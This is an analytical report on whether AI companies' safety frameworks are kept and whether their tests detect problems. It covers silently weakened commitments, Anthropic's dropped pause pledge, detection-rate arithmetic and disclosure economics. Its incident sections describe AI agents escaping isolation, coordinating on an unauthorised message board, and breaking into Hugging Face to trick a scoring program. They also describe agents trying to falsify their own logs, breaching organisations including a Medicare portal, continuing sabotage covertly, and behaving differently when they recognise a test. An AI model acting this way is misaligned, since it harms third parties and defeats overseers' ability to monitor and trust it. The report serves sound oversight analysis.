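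*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

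These scores look worse than they are. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 54%, so the assessment partly measured practices that no AI company has adopted yet. It also reflected one nonprofit's idea of good risk management, because several of the graders worked at SaferAI and took their standard from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they checked whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality or whether the company kept it. A careless company with a well-written document could therefore outscore a careful company with a short one.

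The grades are more useful as a measure of whether anyone could ever show that a company had violated its framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine afterward whether it did what it promised. If so, a company with a low score may have no known violations because it promised so little.

The White House commitments of 2023 had a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes how their scope changed between the two rounds of signing. The seven companies that signed in July promised safeguards only for models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a new model slightly worse than a rival's wasn't covered. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed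 that gap but still excluded each company's less powerful models. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies had kept some kinds of earlier voluntary commitments better than others, and they expect the same with safety frameworks.

### Changing the rule in time

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of a model's weights. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, employees working for a foreign government) from the threats the standard covers. The new one also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

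Anthropic called this a minor revision and disclosed it in a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked. But the company narrowed the commitment just before having to meet it, and an auditor who checked the new model against the new footnote would have found no violation.

Zhu set out to measure how often companies change such promises and whether they tell anyone. He collected every public version he could find of twelve companies' frameworks, 43 in all, some of them from the Internet Archive. He then took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced each commitment from the older text to its counterpart in the newer one. A change counted as material if it altered any of six things:

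- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds (from "must" down to "may")
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a given result

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI's four revisions came with no account. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies properly identified 140 of them (36%), named only the general subject of another 134, and didn't mention the remaining 118 (30%).

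Zhu classes 64% of changes as "silent", but this includes changes that were announced vaguely. Only 30% were not announced at all, which is what "silent" ordinarily means. The 30% figure is less reliable, because it was 53% before Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the combined figure fell only from 67% to 64%. It is hard to decide whether a sentence such as "we refined our processes" announces anything. Versions of Claude did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but considerably less about whether the company had announced them. Using Anthropic's models to help grade Anthropic and its rivals is a little awkward, but Zhu released the texts and the codes, so anyone can repeat the work.

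Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. If these are counted too, the share falls to just under half of roughly 480 changes.

Counting changes can't establish whether the new promises made up for the old, because each weakening counts as one regardless of severity. Microsoft's move from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve counts the same as Anthropic giving up a promise to stop training a model it could not secure. A change by OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework kept only a clause allowing outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

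Companies also disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. By the stricter standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Companies left weakenings out completely only slightly more often (33% compared with 30%), so most of the gap comes from describing them more vaguely. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling but draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write these summaries may simply be proudest of what they added.

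A redline largely solves the problem. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that a reader of the company's prose summaries would have missed or misunderstood. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for Version 3.0 of its policy, its largest revision.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

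The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. Later versions allowed interim measures in some cases, but in the May 2025 version Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures, and to delete the model's weights if necessary. These promises did not depend on what any other company did.

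Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended them. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate much of AI research, for example, the recommended industry standard is a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and public reports. Anthropic hopes to meet the industry standard but no longer commits to doing so alone.

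Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until it matches them.

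The most likely situation is a third one, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell whether any of them is. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need, and that its old lists of required controls were too rigid.

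Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Gallagher quotes him saying they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold would force the company into a ruinous pause, the staff who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe that anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable call because of this pressure.

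Critics saw the rewrite as confirmation of what they had expected. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that hurt returns. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important of those she collected, because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws can't address. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is less critical. It agrees that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but stresses that the company did not weaken any existing protections.

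Both readings are compatible with the text. Anthropic's models were no less protected on 25 February than on 23 February, but the company had given up a promise about later models. That promise mattered only if Anthropic would have kept it even if doing so seriously hurt the company, and withdrawing it showed that Anthropic probably would not have. Saying so openly is better than leaving a pledge in place that the staff no longer believed in. But Karnofsky's point about pressure supports letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold at least as strongly as it supports removing the penalty.

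The policy goes only partway toward that. It mainly adds a requirement for regular risk reports, which must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to estimate the risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to report any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

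Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism freely, apart from confidential details.

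Roughly once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This would supply some of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues found missing. But the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and a company can comply with a policy more easily after removing its hardest rule.

Anthropic was open about the central change, the end of its pause pledge, which Zhu counts as properly announced. The company published about 14,000 words explaining why it had revised the policy, but left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

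Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best. That was never in doubt, and it does not commit the company to pausing. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has the appendix that ties the company's commitments to what competitors do.

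Other companies have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. The institute published grades for nine developers, which Axios reports were based on seven reviewers' assessments of 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

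The grades are weak evidence about compliance. They rest largely on public documents and a company survey. Four of the nine companies, including the three that failed, did not answer the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a missing response. Several reviewers are prominent advocates with strong views on the dangers of AI. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because customers add their own safeguards to those models.

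The charge that companies change their own rules is easier to verify, because Zhu's collection contains the relevant texts. Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change. OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may now consider how its risks compare with competitors' when it decides whether to release a model. If every company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, one careless company can lead all the others to weaken theirs.

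### When caution cost something

Published rules sometimes change what companies do. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work. Filters need extra computing power and block some harmless requests, but they are a much smaller burden than a pause.

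The pauses and restrictions of 2026 were a greater burden on companies, and their causes are harder to separate. When a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, shortly before announcing that the model had reached that level for hacking. The restrictions were roughly what a reader of the framework would have expected. This is probably the strongest evidence that a published rule slowed a company down.

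But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a company with no framework might also have tightened its controls after that. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's decision to pause training in August. Stronger evidence would be a company stopping work because of a threshold when nothing had gone wrong and nobody was watching. No public example from 2026 fits this well.

The September pause has a clearer cause. A research model had exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet, and OpenAI responded by halting training of its most advanced models. A Senate hearing on rogue AI in the same month can only have added to the pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and barred internet access. The company set teams of agents to try to break out of their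 restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

The pause therefore lasted less than a month. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, which is plausible, but it gave no figure that outsiders could check. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no confirmation that training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

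OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overreach that its own tests had found. The thresholds in its framework cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not deception. However, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment in some circumstances, so the rules may have played a part. Outside pressure may have too, since a release so soon after the September pause would have looked bad. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them and ignores their instructions. Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, which may be accurate.

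Similarly, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April although, by its own account, its framework had not required it to. Defenders can fairly answer that a company doesn't need a rule to be careful, and that both decisions cost sales. But neither company would clearly break a published rule if it decided differently next time.

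## Do the processes detect problems and prevent harm?

Under most safety frameworks, a company runs tests and acts on the results. If the tests miss a problem, the company can follow every rule it has published and still release a dangerous model. A clean result is good evidence of safety only if the test has a high detection rate, which is the probability of finding a problem that exists.

### What a clean result is worth

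Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models have a serious hidden problem, and that a test for it never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 90% of the cases, it catches 45 of them, and 955 models pass, including 5 with the problem. A model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of having the problem. If the test detects 50% of the cases, 975 models pass, including 25 with the problem, and the chance is 2.6%. At a detection rate of 20%, the chance is 4.0%, only slightly lower than the 5% before testing.

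By Bayes' rule, if p is the chance of a problem before testing and d is the detection rate, the chance of a problem after a clean result is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. False alarms make little difference to this chance. If the 90% test also flagged a tenth of the sound models, it would rise only from 0.52% to 0.58%.

Running more tests helps if they miss problems for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch half of the problems will together catch three quarters, which brings the 5% down to 1.3%. But if both miss the same problems, the second test adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.6%. Anthropic describes the sources of evidence in its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview as "often independent", so the value of combining them depends on how often that is true.

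### A conclusion and the evidence for it

Alexa Pan, who analyzed that assessment in July 2026, largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview but finds only weak evidence that the assessment was reliable. These judgments are compatible because someone who already thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals can agree that the risk was very low without having learned much from the tests.

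Anthropic's publications partly support both judgments. The company first asks whether the model would attempt something harmful, then whether monitoring and security would stop it. On the first question, it relies partly on history. It argues that earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a consistent harmful goal across so much use, so people would have seen signs of one, and nobody did. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar development process, but Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. It also concedes that a model could in principle behave well for months because it could not risk getting caught, though it considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

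This is mostly an argument for a low starting probability, and the evidence from testing is thinner. Before training, Anthropic checks the model's practice tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. It found and fixed numerous problems, but it says it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of the check, and the model's behavior in training showed that some bad tasks got through. A separate check looked for tasks that might reward the pursuit of power and found none that scored highly. That may well be good news, but the check has no stated detection rate.

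Anthropic acknowledges that it made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It says these were tolerable for this model but reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### Hiding a fault on purpose

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant a known fault and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would reward, even when those programs were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed.

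Three of the four teams found the fault, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In the example above, the remaining risk could therefore be anywhere from almost none to 4%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would find some other fault.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, but it has not found that small changes to its normal training readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This is mildly reassuring about how often such faults arise by accident, but it also suggests that auditors have few realistic examples to practice on. Anthropic did that research with Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

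Britain's AI Security Institute used a related method, in which testers start the model partway into misconduct. Mythos Preview did not sabotage an ordinary research task, so testers who used ordinary tasks alone would have reported no problem. But when the institute supplied a record in which the earlier steps were already heading toward sabotage, the model continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and usually did so covertly, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

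### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could make tests less likely to catch the models that are most important to catch. A model with harmful tendencies could behave well whenever it recognized a test. More tests of the same sort would not help, because they would miss the same models.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. They knew they were taking a test, and some had read about how its designers scored it. They believed a correct answer would count only if they had reached it in the intended way. METR and Redwood Research, who investigated the agents' behavior, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,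 reports that the agents had also started a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. This effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer. But anyone who relied on those logs would have been using records that the agents had tried to falsify.

The Claude models in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed that month made roughly the opposite mistake. They attacked real organizations believing they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The testing partner had told them it was a simulation, so it is debatable whether they were misaligned or just misinformed. Either way, a company can't dismiss bad behavior in a test by saying the model knew it was in a simulation, since a model may also believe that when its actions are real.

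### The alarms before the break-in

The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report of the same day give a fairly full account of the safeguards:

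- Isolation from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had this in place, and the agents got around it.
- The filters, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its public products. These were off. OpenAI leaves the filters off in such tests so that it can measure a model's full ability.
- Monitoring of the model's chain of thought. OpenAI already used this on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.
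- Security monitoring of OpenAI's own network. This was on, and it raised alarms.

The last of these is the most instructive. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Responders traced a security alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service by overloading it, another alert led OpenAI to take the service offline and block the weaknesses it had found. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they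 broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI had detected the problem at least twice before the agents reached Hugging Face. A detection rate should cover the whole process, including the people. If a monitor flags 80% of dangerous episodes and the staff stop half of those it flags, the process stops 40%. A company that published only the first figure would make its process look twice as effective as it is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote that they "should have".

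Hugging Face, the victim, was the first company to notice the break-in. It announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and this time staff began stopping the evaluations. They found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled those credentials.

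OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, only one day after making the connection. The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. Forlini points out that it omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than the account Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier. She also reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The independent investigation therefore did not cover the alerts of May and June, where OpenAI's conduct looks worst.

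OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because some agents wrote in plain English that what they were doing was probably unauthorized. But OpenAI also says that during its investigation it improved its monitoring for the kinds of behavior in this incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly tested it on the same incident it used to improve it. A later model may also reveal less in its chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra does. And the alert of 27 June shows that paging the security team does not guarantee that someone will stop the run.

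OpenAI has changed its rules on both points. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had covered the June alert, anyone who wanted to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false.

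### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic discovered its own breaches by looking for them after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest dated from April. The tests were supposed to be separated from the real internet, but a misconfiguration had broken that separation, and any routine monitoring in place had not detected this in about three months. Anthropic started searching on 23 July, identified three incidents within a day, and suspended all its hacking evaluations. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to make the same kind of search.

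The Australian case took the longest to come out. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved non-public data. Like the agents in the ExploitGym test, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from documents the government later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

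OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. It said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI had notified Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, when it knew far less. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, objected to the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. He also asked why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

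| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in at least two of the three | OpenAI |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| When it told the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September |

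All of these incidents happened during the companies' internal work, much of it safety testing. They are therefore poor evidence of how well the safeguards on public products work, and OpenAI's agents were running without those safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If that result holds up, the safeguards OpenAI describes to the public are useful, but OpenAI had run some of its most capable models without them.

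### Harm that did not happen

The processes have also had successes. Anthropic fixed numerous faulty training tasks before Mythos Preview practiced on them. The British testers found the model's readiness to continue sabotage, and OpenAI's own tests led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Even late discoveries were useful. At least two of the organizations that Claude models broke into, and apparently the Australian government, learned of the intrusions only because the developers went back through their own records and told them.

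Incident counts are hard to interpret because they depend partly on how hard a company looks for incidents. A company that never searches its transcripts will have none to report. Anthropic went from no known breaches to three in two days because it had learned more about its models, which had not become more dangerous. A rise in disclosed incidents can mean worse models or better detection, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how thoroughly the company searched.

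Prevented harm is harder still to count, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a filter stops a thousand conversations about biological weapons, most of them would probably have come to nothing, and the filter's log can't show which, if any, would have led to harm. For the rarest harms, even a good safeguard makes almost no visible difference to the statistics. Suppose a company's models would cause a catastrophe once every 50 years on average without safeguards, and once every 100 years with them. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 94% without the safeguards and 97% with them. Someone who began with even odds on whether the safeguards worked would be about 51% confident after three such years.

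Frequent, smaller failures are much easier to study because a company can run the same tasks with and without a safeguard and compare the results, as OpenAI did to get its hundredfold figure. So the best evidence that safeguards work concerns these failures, although the frameworks exist mainly to prevent disasters that may never happen.

### Trial and error

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's launch safety reports and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, had a closer view of these processes than most critics. After resigning, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* in early October 2026 headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

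He criticizes the practice behind the reports. He does not call the reports false or theater, though he oversaw them and so would not be a neutral judge of that. In passages that Mint quotes, he argues that OpenAI is not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and that its culture starts from "unimpeded optimism" about fixing problems as they come up. After the break-in and the later disclosures, he wrote, the company was "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are".

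Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems. Adding redundancy would be expensive, but engineers are familiar with it. Waiting for the new science could mean stopping for an unknown length of time, since by his own account nobody knows how to make models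 reliably safe in this way.

In a statement reported by Mint, OpenAI replied that it keeps its models' abilities within what it can control and protect, and that it will stop training or withhold a model if it has to. It also pointed to improved monitoring and more work with outside evaluators. The pauses were real, but the main ones came after something had gone wrong, which is close to Robinson's complaint. The statement also leaves his point about missing expertise largely unanswered. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, was more forthcoming, calling the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and saying that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog thezvi reproduces Achiam's remarks, thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence.

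The essay also started an argument about iterative deployment between Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, and an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon. Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea, which had perhaps made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3. Roon answered that it had been "a massive success", because if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found out. Brundage then narrowed his objection. He said companies should learn from real-world use what they can't learn otherwise, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up the release without speeding up the learning. He also thought the term gave people an excuse to be sloppy.

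After that, the two disagreed less than they seemed to. Roon's defense works for failures that are small enough to survive and that teach the company something new. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably qualifies, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". But the research model behind most of it had never been deployed, and there had been smaller warnings first. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board in May, traced an alert to it in June, and restarted the evaluations in July before the people in charge understood what the board was. Trial and error depends on learning from errors, and OpenAI had not learned from these smaller ones before the break-in.

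## Does having to publish change what companies do?

A company that expects outsiders to read about its failures has an extra reason to prevent them. Economists argue that this pressure can work without any law, because outsiders will infer that a company that keeps quiet is hiding something bad. The argument depends on conditions that AI companies mostly don't meet, and legislators have tried to create some of them.

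### What silence gives away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument separately in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose four companies have safety scores of 90, 60, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and wants readers to think well of it. It can publish the score with proof or stay silent, but it can't lie.

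If all four stay silent, readers who know the four scores but not which company got which will assume each company scored the average, 47.5. The company with 90 therefore does better by publishing. Readers then assume each silent company scored about 33, the average of 60, 30 and 10, so the company with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average for the remaining two to 20, so the company with 30 publishes. Readers can then work out that the last company scored 10.

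If readers can't check the scores, all four companies claim 90. Readers know that any company would say this, so they go back to assuming 47.5. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener share some interests, and less so as their interests diverge. An AI company doesn't want a customer's agent to delete the customer's files, so its warning about that is somewhat informative. Its interests are further from the public's on whether the model should be sold at all.

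Outsiders could validate only a minority of the claims in the studies described earlier, so much of what AI companies publish is closer to the second case than the first. Several other assumptions also fail:

- Proof is free. Suppose it costs the equivalent of 15 points. The companies with 90 and 60 still publish, but the company with 30 would be left with 15, which is less than the 20 it gets by staying silent alongside the worst company. Readers can't tell those two apart. xAI says the cost can be very high. It sued California over a separate law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).
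- Every company knows its score. If some companies have never run the test, silence may only mean ignorance, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, and a company with a bad result can hide among them. A company may even prefer not to look.
- Readers notice what is missing. If they go on giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt, at 47.5, the companies with 30 and 10 will never publish.
- Safety is a single number. A company with fifty results can publish the best twenty, and readers may not know the other thirty exist.

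A law can require companies to publish safety results and punish them for lying, which addresses part of the problem. It is much harder for a law to ensure that readers understand the results or have another company to choose.

### Restaurants, mines and labels

Restaurant hygiene should be close to the ideal case for disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades, based on inspectors' scores, for restaurants to display in their windows. A customer who saw a C could eat elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

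A later study overturned the result on illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness would have fallen afterward anyway, and a comparison with the whole state made the fall look like an effect of the grades. When they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

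The reanalysis removes the best evidence that the grades protected anyone. The grades may still have been useful, because the reanalysis concerned illness, and a restaurant may clean its kitchen without measurably changing hospital admissions. But if researchers could be wrong about this for 16 years, even with hospital records and a clear starting date, nobody should expect to measure the effect of system cards from a few years of AI incidents.

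The evidence from mining is better. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where people would see them. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered (*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, 2017). Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners changed how people worked as well as what they reported. Christensen and colleagues think this probably happened because investors became more aware of safety.

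AI companies may soon face some of this pressure. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the warning. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement. But the mining companies were reporting citations written by government inspectors, in units that readers could compare across mines, whereas an AI company that moved its system card into its annual report would still be reporting its own assessment of itself.

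Food labels are closer to that arrangement, since the manufacturer writes the label and the government rarely checks it. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which Ho co-wrote, uses this history to argue that disclosure laws tend to fail in three ways. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, the requirement may not be enforced, and accurate information may still change nothing. The paper is about training data, but these three failures are a useful checklist for safety laws too.

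A duty to disclose can also make companies behave worse. After the US required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI company could similarly warn that every model might be dangerous, until customers stop reading the warnings.

### The Nimrod safety case

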